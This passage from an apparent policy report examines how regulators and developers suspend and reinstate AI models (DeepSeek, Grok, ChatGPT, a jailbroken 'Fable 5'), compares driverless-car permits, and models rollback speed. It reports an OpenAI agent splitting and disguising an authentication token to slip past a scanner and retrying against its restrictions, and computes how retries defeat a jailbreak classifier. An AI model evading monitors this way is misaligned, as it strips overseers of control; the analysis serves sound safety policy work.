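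One Italian authority had forbidden DeepSeek to handle Italians' data, while another was working with the company to make its service to them more honest. AGCM's approach got more out of DeepSeek. Its procedure let the company propose its own changes, most of them inexpensive, whereas the Garante had demanded that DeepSeek leave and could not enforce the demand.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025 and began testing the service. It found problems with DeepSeek's privacy policy and with data going to other companies. Because fixing them would take considerable time, it recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app in the meantime. DeepSeek agreed and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. It stopped downloads at 6 pm on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App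 New Downloads Suspended* (2025).

The suspension applied only to new downloads from the app stores. People who already had the app could still use it, and the website still worked for everybody. The PIPC advised users not to type personal information into DeepSeek until the inspection was over.

The inspection found that DeepSeek had been sending Korean users' prompts to Volcano, a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, without asking or telling them. In April the PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had transferred, improve its security and appoint a representative in South Korea, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). If DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the force of an official order, and DeepSeek would have 60 days to report what it had done. The PIPC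 also planned to check at least twice, Asia Business Daily reported.

DeepSeek returned to the app stores on 28 April, four days after the PIPC announced its findings. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean, named the four foreign companies that received users' data, and given users a way to refuse the transfers and keep their data out of training. It also said it did not serve children under 14. But a PIPC official said the commission had not yet verified that the prompts already sent to Volcano had been deleted.

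DeepSeek therefore met the publicly visible conditions, but its app returned before anyone had confirmed the condition that mattered most to existing users. The PIPC still had follow-up checks to carry out. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, seven months after the app's return.

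The Korean regulator had much more success with DeepSeek than the Italian one did in the same month. This may be partly because it asked for less, since a company that pauses downloads loses only new users. DeepSeek had also accepted that Korean law applied to it.

### Grok in January 2026

In early January 2026 people used Grok, many of them on X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images without their consent. xAI had disabled Grok's X account in July 2025 after it posted antisemitic messages, but this time the company began with a narrower step. On 8 January it limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). That reduced the number of people who could make such images and made those people easier to trace, but anyone willing to pay could still make them.

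Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent X notices on 3 and 8 January. It demanded technical safeguards to prevent content that broke Malaysian law, including section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which bans obscene and grossly offensive material online. X's replies concentrated on letting users report bad images, according to The Vibes' *MCMC temporarily blocks access to Grok* (2026). Users can report an image only after it exists, when others may already have copied it. On 11 January the MCMC restricted access to Grok and said the restriction would last until X and xAI had effective safeguards in place to protect women and children (Yusof, 2026, *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok*).

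Indonesia had blocked Grok a day earlier. Its communications ministry can block online services that carry prohibited content, including pornography. In 2025 it blocked more than 2.7 million items, about three-quarters of them related to gambling (The Star, *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance*, 2026). Italy's Garante had no comparable system to use against DeepSeek. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok (Berry, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, 2026), and the Philippines briefly blocked it later that month.

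On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

### How the Grok blocks ended

The MCMC met X's representatives on 21 January and lifted the restriction two days later. The regulator said it did so because X had confirmed that it had implemented the required measures, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The MCMC promised to keep monitoring Grok. It had also appointed lawyers to begin legal proceedings against X and xAI, but did not say what those would involve, according to APSN (2026).

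Indonesia conditionally restored access on 1 February, after X sent the communications minister a letter describing its safeguards and plans. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called the letter "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", and the ministry planned to keep verifying X's measures.

Neither government set a standard that an outsider could check. "Effective safeguards" might mean that Grok refuses 90% of such requests or 99.99%, and both governments announced its return based on what X had told them. A simple test would have been more convincing. If officials had tried 300 varied requests that used to work and Grok had refused them all, they could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 still got through. Testing requests for images of children is legally harder because any that got through would create an illegal image, but officials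 could have tested requests involving consenting adults.

### Slower cases in the EU, the UK and South Korea

Other regulators left Grok running while they investigated. In early January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records*. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act and opened a formal investigation later that month. The order stopped X from discarding evidence about how its safeguards had failed, which the Commission would need for a fine, but it did not protect anybody from new images.

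The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can fine a company directly, but it normally needs a court order to block a service in the UK. South Korea's Media and Communications Commission ordered X on 14 January to set up measures to protect young people from harmful Grok content. Digital Policy Alert's *Media and Communications Commission ordered X to establish safety measures* (2026) describes this as an interim ruling in a continuing investigation.

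X made its biggest changes within a week of the first block, when these cases had barely started. The blocks probably contributed to the changes but were not the only cause. X also faced the new British investigation and widespread public anger, and it could lose far more business in Europe than in Malaysia.

### How easily people get round a block

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a person's internet traffic through a computer elsewhere, so someone in Milan can appear to be in Zurich. This gets around a company's location-based block, such as the one OpenAI used, and usually a block by local internet providers too. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* cites VPNs as a reason software is difficult to ban.

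The best evidence on how people evade such blocks comes from Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, and found that the ban led to a significant rise in the use of tools for evading blocks. They also found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, which suggests that many of them quickly found a way back to ChatGPT or a substitute. Programmers are unusually good at getting around blocks, though, so the rest of the population may have evaded the ban much less.

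Removing an app from a store is a little harder to evade, because the stores check the country of a user's account as well as the location of the connection. A VPN alone may therefore not make the app available again, as TechRadar's *DeepSeek disappears from the Italian App Store and Google Play Store* (2025) cautioned. This hardly mattered for DeepSeek, since anyone could open the website without a VPN.

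Evasion of a national block matters more when the service harms people other than its user. If an Italian uses a VPN to reach a chatbot that mishandles data, most of the risk falls on that person, who has at least been warned. Grok's images, however, harmed the people whose photographs were used. A block in Malaysia did not stop a man in another country from using a Malaysian woman's picture, and an abuser in Kuala Lumpur could get around it with a VPN. When a service harms others in this way, a national block is useful mainly as pressure on the company to change the service everywhere.

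### Whether changes for one country spread to others

OpenAI extended much of what Italy had demanded to users in other countries. It gave all European users the form for keeping their conversations out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, and also offered some of the new information outside Europe. The whole EU has the same privacy law, so a separate version for Italy would have had little benefit for OpenAI and invited the same complaint from other EU countries. Europe's privacy regulators had also set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

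DeepSeek kept its changes local. It wrote special privacy provisions for South Korea and designed its Italian warning to appear when somebody writes in Italian. X banned all users of Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but it blocked the generation of such images only where they were illegal. A woman's protection from generated images therefore depended on the law where the abuser was, or appeared to be.

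Companies seem to extend a change to other countries when it costs them little or when many regulators want the same thing. A company can publish a notice across a whole continent at little expense, but it loses customers wherever it blocks a popular use of an image generator.

### Whether the law matched the fault

Italy's action against ChatGPT began with a leak, but none of the nine conditions dealt with leaks or security. The bug prompted the Garante to look at ChatGPT, and it then acted on what it considered wider breaches of privacy law. Italians who had heard about the leaked card details might have assumed that the ban was meant to prevent another leak.

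The law suited the DeepSeek case well, since the Korean inspection confirmed that the app was sending prompts to a third company without consent. Pausing downloads was a less suitable remedy because it kept new people off the app but left existing users, whose data was already at risk, to protect themselves.

The laws used against Grok addressed the images directly, but the blocks also cut people in Indonesia and Malaysia off from unrelated uses, such as help with homework or computer code. A government can usually block only a whole website or app. xAI alone could switch off just the image editing, so the blocks may have been the quickest way for the two governments to make it do that.

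Some faults involve neither personal data nor forbidden content. If Amazon's researchers had taken their report on Fable 5 to the Garante, the regulator would have had trouble finding a breach of privacy law in a model that looks for flaws in software. In the EU, such a case would now go to the Commission under the AI Act.

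## Bringing a suspended model back

Grok returned to Indonesia and Malaysia largely because X said it had dealt with the problem. ChatGPT returned to Italy after OpenAI had worked through a published list of conditions, and Fable 5 returned after two weeks of private negotiation. Reinstatement criteria, the conditions a suspended model must meet before it returns, have so far fallen into five main kinds, and meeting some of them proves much less than meeting others.

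### What each kind of condition proves

The most obvious condition for restoring a suspended model is that the reported fault no longer occurs. Staff repeat the request or attack that caused the fault and check that it no longer does so. If the model passes, the developer has understood the report and acted on it. But there may be many other ways to produce the same fault, and a developer could meet this condition by blocking a single phrase.

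Showing that a whole class of faults has become rarer is harder and more useful than showing that one fault is fixed. Somebody has to define the class, and the developer has an incentive to define it narrowly. After Amazon's report on Fable 5, the class could have been "requests that use Amazon's technique" or "all requests that get forbidden help with hacking". Anthropic trained its new classifier to block the behaviour in the report, which is closer to the narrow definition.

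Testing by an outside body reduces the risk that the developer will interpret the results in its own favor. Its value depends on how much time the testers had, what they could access, and whether they may publish their findings. CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, but the public knows their opinion only through Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to also share the safeguards it builds after future jailbreaks for independent testing.

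Monitoring shortens a failure if the fix doesn't work, but it isn't evidence that the fix works. Shortening the failure may be enough for a moderate fault, but not for one that does its damage in a minute.

Promises about future conduct are the weakest evidence about the model, because a company can make them without changing the model. They make most sense when the company's own behaviour was part of the problem, for example if it hid an incident.

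In the table, "no" means that neither the company nor the government announced anything of the kind before the model returned.

| Case | Reported fault gone | Whole class reduced | Outside test of the fix | Monitoring | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Mostly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Yes, in over 99% of cases | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
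| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Partly | No | No | Yes, by the regulator | Unclear |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | On X's word | No | No | Yes, by the regulators | Yes |

OpenAI never brought back its faulty GPT-4o update, so the table leaves it out. Fable 5 was the only model whose fix was tested by an outside body, CAISI, before it returned. CAISI was independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the department that had ordered the shutdown, so it was not independent of the dispute.

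### How to test a fix

Testers should start by running the reported attack on the suspended version. If the attack fails, they have not reproduced the fault, so a pass on the repaired version is not evidence that the repair worked.

Repeating the original attack on the repaired version is necessary, but it shows little about whether variants would succeed. For example, a scanner blocked an action by OpenAI's long-running model because the action contained an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves, and joined them only while its program was running, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked. Anyone who tested the scanner by resending the original action would have concluded that it worked.

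A better test includes many variants of the attack. Testers can reword it, translate it, spread it over several messages, hide it in a story or aim it at different software. The people who build the fix should not see these variants beforehand. Some testers should know exactly how the fix works, since attackers will try to find out.

If a model has no failures in 3,000 independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, by the same sampling formula used in the search for rare faults. With three failures, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 390.

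Making the trials independent is difficult. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 techniques, each tried in 100 slightly different wordings, and each technique works in nearly all its wordings or in none. The testers then have about 30 independent results, which is enough to conclude only that fewer than 1 in 10 such techniques would work.

The result also applies only to the kind of request that the testers tried. If all 3,000 were English requests about flaws in websites, the testers could not infer any limit on the failure rate for requests in Portuguese or requests about power station software. Attackers also look for techniques that work and share them, rather than picking techniques at random.

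### What "blocked in over 99% of cases" leaves open

An attacker can keep retrying, as OpenAI's long-running model did against its restrictions. If Anthropic's new classifier blocks exactly 99% of attempts with Amazon's technique, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 69 attempts and about 95% after 299. A simple program could send that many requests in a few minutes. If the classifier blocked 99.9%, the attacker would need about ten times as many attempts, which a program could still make easily.

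Closing accounts gives limited protection unless the developer recognises when the same person is behind several of them. If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, each account has about a 5% chance of getting a request through. With 14 accounts, which cost $280 at $20 each, a person has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts to get past the classifier may not be independent. If it always gives the same verdict on the same text, resending a blocked request achieves nothing, but the 1% of requests that get through might consist of particular wordings that always work. Once somebody posts one online, everybody else can succeed on the first attempt, although the classifier's average has hardly changed. A developer could test for this by resending a sample of both blocked and successful requests, and could publish how the results varied as well as the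 average.

Retrying a jailbreak until it works on Fable 5 may not help an attacker much, if Anthropic is right that the answers that get through are too vague to use. But Anthropic's draft severity scale scores a jailbreak lower if it takes many retries, which makes sense only if a person has to do the retrying.

For a dangerous ability, a reinstatement test should measure how often an attacker succeeds within a realistic budget of time, money and accounts. A result such as "no success in 10,000 attempts by each of 20 skilled testers" is much more informative than a percentage based on single requests.

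### Returning in part

A developer that is fairly confident in a fix can first bring the model back for only some users or some types of use. This restores part of the service while the developer collects evidence about the fix, but what it learns depends on which users or types of use it chooses.

When trusted users get access first, as with Mythos 5, they can reveal faults that appear without an attack. A model that breaks out of its sandbox because it is too persistent will probably do so whether the user is a bank or a criminal. Trusted users will also complain when the model refuses harmless requests. But they have little reason to attack it, so a month without incidents among them is almost no evidence of how well it would resist attacks from the public.

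Lower usage limits slow attackers down and give monitoring more time to detect them. With a cap of 50 requests a day, the 299 attempts in the example above would take one account six days instead of a few minutes. In a fictional case from O'Brien and colleagues, the company keeps a reduced hourly limit for several months, until it has identified the culprits and added more tracking. Fable 5 also came back with a limit: until 7 July, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to use separate credits. Anthropic did not present this as a safety measure, and half a weekly allowance is enough for an attacker to make many attempts.

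Sending risky requests to a fallback model, as Fable 5 does with Opus 4.8, keeps the rest of the service running, but it works best when the fallback lacks the dangerous ability altogether.

A partial return can also drag on and leave other customers waiting, because there is less pressure to finish the repair once the most important customers have the model back. Each stage of the return therefore needs its own condition for moving to the next.

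### Counting the harmless requests refused

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests Fable 5's new classifier blocks than the old one. A developer can estimate the increase by running both classifiers on the same recorded requests, without using the new one's results to block anything.

Suppose that in a million recorded requests the new classifier blocks 3,000 that the old one let through. Expert reviewers read 300 of these, chosen at random, and judge 285 (95%) harmless. The new classifier therefore refuses about 2,850 more harmless requests per million, give or take about 75 for sampling error. It also stops about 150 more harmful ones, or one for every 19 harmless requests it refuses. That ratio would be acceptable if the harmful requests could lead to attacks on hospitals, but not if the answers were available in any textbook.

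The developer should report the refusal rate for each main kind of work, because an average can hide a high rate in one group. A security engineer might have a fifth of her requests refused while most users never notice the change. Users also learn what a model refuses and stop asking, so the number of refusals falls even though the model has become no more useful. To avoid mistaking this fall for an improvement, the developer can run a fixed set of harmless but suspicious-looking tasks, such as real debugging jobs, on every version.

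If a fallback model answers the blocked requests, counting refusals overstates the loss to users. To estimate that loss, experts can compare the two models' answers to a sample of the blocked requests without knowing which model wrote each answer.

### Cruise and the permit system

Driverless cars also run on software that can fail in rare situations, and California has for years had a system for suspending them. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars without a driver, and another to offer them to the public.

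On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, who fell into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the Cruise car braked to a stop, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath it, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph. The DMV wrote that Cruise met officials the next day and showed them a video that ended at the first stop. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

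The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect, but still allowed the company to test cars with a safety driver. The accident had involved a car in the public service. The DMV also suspended the driverless test cars because they might react in the same way, much as a developer might suspect that an older model shares a newer one's fault.

Cruise had to show that it had "taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". It could request a hearing within 60 days, but the suspension would continue in the meantime. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department had told Cruise how to apply to get its permits back, and suspensions had no set length.

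Cruise had to correct two deficiencies that called for different evidence. It could use closed-track tests to show that its cars now stayed still after hitting somebody, but it couldn't use a software update to show that it would give officials the whole video next time.

Cruise never resumed driverless service in California. General Motors, its owner, gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024, and the California State Assembly lists both driverless permits as lost.

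### Waymo's freeway ban

The DMV took a narrower approach to Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo cars had 13 reported incidents involving freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026, according to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026). Waymo filed a recall and kept the cars off freeways while it prepared a software update. The cars were starting to return by late July, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

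On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard", but still allowed them on other streets. A DMV spokesperson said the new incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The earlier repair had lasted a little over three months. Waymo may have fixed the situations it knew about without fixing the whole class of similar ones, though neither Waymo nor the DMV has published enough to confirm this.

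The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has taken "effective corrective actions", as quoted in the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect that proof in real traffic.

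Later in November, Waymo filed two federal recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where a person directs traffic. They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes, as The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* noted. At the end of the month, the DMV had not given a date for lifting the ban.

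Under its revised rules, the California DMV can restrict an operator's fleet size, area, road types or hours, or require a person in the car, if a problem does not call for a full suspension. San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department welcomed this in a joint letter (SFMTA, 2025). The DMV may also immediately suspend cars under an open federal recall of their driving software. Waymo's recalls cover its whole fleet, so the DMV could arguably have suspended every Waymo car.

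To have a restriction lifted, the operator submits data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies. If the DMV is satisfied, it "shall lift" the restriction, so it has no obvious basis for demanding unrelated concessions. By contrast, most of Anthropic's promises before Fable 5's return were about later models.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

The United States does not issue permits for general-purpose AI models, so the government cannot restore a model's permit or add conditions to it. Officials have to use another legal power, as the Commerce Department did with export law, and that power may not include a procedure for bringing a suspended model back.

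A freeway also has clear boundaries, so Waymo can tell its cars to stay off Route 101. But a developer that wants to prevent a model from being used for hacking needs a classifier to identify those requests, and the classifier makes mistakes.

Evidence of safety is also easier to collect for cars. Bystanders film a car that drives at the police, while a chatbot can give someone dangerous advice in private. Jailbreakers also keep searching for prompts that make a chatbot misbehave, whereas road crews don't arrange their cones to confuse Waymo's cars. A car's safety record is therefore a better guide to its future behavior than a chatbot's is.

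Under California's system, an operator knows who decides on reinstatement, what to submit and how to ask for a hearing, but the DMV has not published what failure rate it would accept.

### Criteria to write before an incident

O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for the return of any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and a plan for retiring it if no fix is good enough. They also advise developers who guarantee customers a minimum level of service to include exceptions for suspensions in their contracts. Otherwise, a developer might restore a dangerous model to avoid paying compensation.

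A fuller set of criteria, here for a serious jailbreak of a hosted model, could look like this. The figures are only examples.

| Matter | Condition for return |
|---|---|
| Cause | The developer reproduces the fault on the suspended version and explains it in writing |
| Reported attack | No harmful answer in 3,000 attempts |
| Variants | No success with 300 distinct techniques that the builders of the fix have not seen |
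| Determined attackers | Ten skilled testers who know how the fix works spend two weeks on it, with unlimited retries, and get nothing that weaker public models would not give them |
| Outside check | A body that neither depends on the developer nor ordered the suspension repeats some of the tests and publishes the results |
| Harmless requests | The developer publishes the rise in refusals for each main kind of work, and keeps it below 0.5 percentage points |
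| Stages | Trusted users, then 5% of the public, then everybody, with at least a week at each stage and a list of events that would reverse the return |
| Decision | A named person with no responsibility for revenue decides within seven days of receiving the evidence, and gives written reasons |

There are good arguments against fixing such a list in advance. The list would not fit every fault. Testing a model against three hundred jailbreak techniques would not show whether DeepSeek had deleted the prompts it sent to Volcano, and a model that flatters users needs a different test. A developer that knows the tests can also train its model to pass them while the fault survives in forms the tests don't cover. If the list is legally binding, a regulator might have to readmit a model that meets every condition, even if the regulator's staff have since found a new problem.

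Some faults will also be so new that nobody has a test for them. In a scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a model hijacks other users' requests. The company asks the whole industry to withhold internet access from existing models that used more than 70% as much computing in training as the faulty model, until somebody has designed a suitable test. A list of conditions written before the incident would probably not have included that requirement.

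These objections are much stronger against fixed numbers than against a fixed procedure. A developer or regulator can settle in advance who decides, who tests, what the developer must publish and how long each step may take. It can then set the numbers in the first days of a suspension, once it knows what kind of fault it faces but before anyone has tested the repair. If it waits until it has the test results, it will be tempted to choose a threshold the model has already met.

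## How fast a model can be pulled, and what that costs its users

Careful testing before a model returns lengthens the time its users go without it. Delay before a withdrawal leaves people using the faulty version for longer.

### The four stages of a response

The time it takes to pull a model has four parts. Detection runs from the moment a fault reaches users until somebody who can act learns of it. Decision runs from then until the developer or a government chooses to act. Execution is the time the developer takes to change its own service. Spread is the extra time until everyone else who runs the model, including cloud companies and businesses that resell access, has done the same.

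The table gives rough times for the main cases. A blank means no time is publicly known. Some companies gave only a combined time for two stages, which the table shows under the earlier stage.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Spread | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | | 10 days from leak to order | | | Probably decision |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Under 1 day | About 2 days | Hours for the prompt, about 24 hours for the rollback | | Decision |
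| Grok's account on X, July 2025 | Overnight | Several hours, including execution | | | Unclear |
| Claude routing error, August 2025 | 24 days until complaints jumped | 6 days, including the repair | | 14 days | Detection |
| Grok in Malaysia, January 2026 | | 8 days from first notice to block | | | Probably decision |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Up to 2 days | About 1 day | About 3.5 hours | About half an hour to Amazon's notice | Detection, then decision |
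| OpenAI training agent, September 2026 | 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours, including execution | | | Probably decision |

Execution was not clearly the longest stage in any of these cases. A developer that wants to respond faster will usually gain more from improving its monitoring, or from settling in advance who decides whether to pull a model, than from speeding up execution.

The decision about Fable 5 took most of a day even though the government was in a hurry. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government phoned at 1 pm and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. On that account,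 Anthropic had over four hours' notice before the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and the deadline had already passed.

Anthropic posted its suspension notice at 8:50 pm Eastern time, according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's cloud service posted its own notice 36 minutes later, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

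### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

Problems took much longer to detect in August and September 2025, when three bugs made the Claude models' answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes them as faults in the systems that run the models. The bugs were not dangerous, but a dangerous fault that appeared just as irregularly could have been as hard to find.

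Starting on 5 August, the first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version with a much longer context window. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests. After Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to how it distributed work among its servers, the proportion rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour two days later. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers as the first one, so some people got several poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

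A wrong setting introduced on 25 August caused the second bug. It affected Google's TPU chips, one of three kinds of chip that run Claude, and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The third appeared at about the same time, when new code exposed an old bug in a compiler, the program that translates a model's calculations into instructions for a chip. Claude chooses each next word or piece of a word from a list of likely ones, and the bug sometimes dropped the most likely one. A workaround for another problem had hidden the bug since December 2024, but Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed that problem's underlying cause. The same prompt could then fail on one try and work on the next.

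InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying the bugs created "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Anthropic thanked users on its status page for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs (*Model output quality*, 2025).

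Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but according to FAUN.dev the same repair was not finished until 16 September on Google's cloud and 18 September on Amazon's. The cloud providers had little reason to rush, since at its peak the bug had affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and far fewer on Google's. These two weeks are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a model could be pulled in an emergency. A repair also takes longer to roll out than a block, because it has to work on every platform.

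Anthropic undid the compiler change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not managed to reproduce the fault there.

Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service, but detection was slow again the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding product that the company corrected in April 2026, after 34, 15 and 4 days. The first was a deliberate cut to the model's default thinking time, and Anthropic eventually accepted that users preferred the old setting. The second was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. The third was a system prompt instruction to write less. Several weeks of tests had found no problem with it, but a broader set then showed a 3% drop on one test.

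### What slows execution

Anthropic sells access to Claude both directly and through other companies' clouds, and it depends on those companies to carry out a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026 it asked Amazon to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to the notice copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Some businesses, including cloud customers, pass access on to their own customers. More than seven hours after Anthropic's notice, the web hosting company Netlify announced that requests for Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). The model had probably been unavailable all night, so some software developers may have spent hours looking for a fault in their own code.

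Many businesses also request a particular snapshot by name so that the model's behaviour does not change unexpectedly. This protects them from bad updates they have not adopted. But if they have chosen the faulty snapshot, changing the default in the developer's chatbot does not protect them. The developer must withdraw the snapshot, and programs that request it will fail unless the developer redirects them to another model. Even when a developer permanently retires a model from its chatbot, other programs may still be able to use it. OpenAI said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that models it had removed from ChatGPT would remain available through its programming interface.

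A fallback model needs enough computers to take on the suspended model's requests. Suppose the suspended model handles 30% of a developer's requests and the fallback handles 40%. If the fallback's computers can handle a fifth more requests, they can immediately take on another 8% of the developer's total. The remaining 22% must wait until staff have loaded the fallback onto the computers that used to run the suspended model.

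Seventy-three minutes after Anthropic's suspension notice for Fable 5, IsDown logged elevated errors on the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Displaced users are a plausible cause, but the log does not give a cause, and it lists similar errors on other days that week. Moving capacity between models can also cause disruptions by itself. OpenAI traced a disruption of about 30 minutes across many of its models to the automated systems that allocate computers among them.

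Agents in the middle of a task are harder to switch to another model than people asking questions. The State of AI, a news site, reported that running sessions failed when Fable 5 went offline and that new requests went to a weaker model. An agent that stops while copying customer records to a new database may leave both databases incomplete. The fallback model can continue the task only if the agent has saved what it has done and why. Anthropic's bug that deleted earlier reasoning made Claude forgetful, repetitive and prone to odd choices of tools, which gives some idea of what happens without that record.

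A developer could refuse new tasks and give running agents ten minutes to save their work. For a minor fault, this is much better than stopping them immediately. It makes little sense if the agents themselves are the danger, because ten minutes is long enough for an agent to copy files or attack another computer. Building agents that save their progress regularly is safer, because the developer can then stop them at any point without losing much work.

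### How staged rollout limits exposure

An example shows how much harm depends on the time a fault stays in use and the number of people who receive it. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users, and each has one conversation a week. That makes about 71 million conversations a day. Suppose also that a new version causes a harmful conversation 1 time in 10,000, and that the developer removes it four days after releasing it to everyone:

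500,000,000 ÷ 7 × 4 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 28,600 harmful conversations

If the developer instead releases the version to 1% of users and catches the fault after two days, the result is:

500,000,000 ÷ 7 × 0.01 × 2 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 140 harmful conversations

The staged rollout reduces the harm by a factor of 200. Exposing a smaller group accounts for a factor of 100, and catching the fault sooner accounts for only a factor of 2.

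The calculation assumes that the fault is equally common every day and in both groups, that the 1% are typical users, and that the full release reaches everyone at once. OpenAI reported the 500 million figure in April 2025, but the fault rate is invented. Many people have more than one conversation a week, but if everyone had ten, both totals would be ten times larger and the ratio would stay the same.

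The least realistic assumption is that the developer catches the fault in the small group within two days. If only 1 in 1,000 harmful conversations leads to a complaint, the full release would produce about seven complaints a day, which staff might notice. The 1% group would produce about one every two weeks, so the chance of any complaint in the first two days would be only 13%. The developer might then see no problem and release the faulty version to everyone.

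A small rollout therefore needs closer monitoring than a full one. Automated monitoring that caught half the harmful conversations would find about 70 in two days, although staff would still have to separate them from false alarms. The developer could also ask volunteers in the small group to review their conversations, or keep the group small for longer. Even if the fault took two weeks to catch, the 1% group would have about 1,000 harmful conversations, far fewer than 28,600.

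By the same figures, after a full release, cutting the time for a rollback from 24 hours to one would prevent about 6,800 harmful conversations, while deciding two days earlier would prevent about 14,300.

### What businesses and defenders lose

Businesses lose whatever they have built on the model, and a contract may not protect them. The State of AI notes that paying companies lost Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else, because an export order overrides a service guarantee.

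The damage was probably limited because the model was new. According to *Total Recall*, an analysis by the business research firm Forrester, many organisations were testing Fable 5 but most had not yet built it into important products. A suspension a year later could have done much more harm, because by then a company might have adjusted its prompts to suit the model, trained its staff to use it, and bought other software without knowing that it depended on the model.

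Security teams also lost a tool for protecting other people. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by a group that organises public tests of AI safeguards, argues that attackers are exploiting newly reported flaws ever sooner. Many independent programmers rely on AI coding agents to fix their software in time. If they fix it more slowly, everyone who uses it is exposed for longer, whether or not they use the model themselves.

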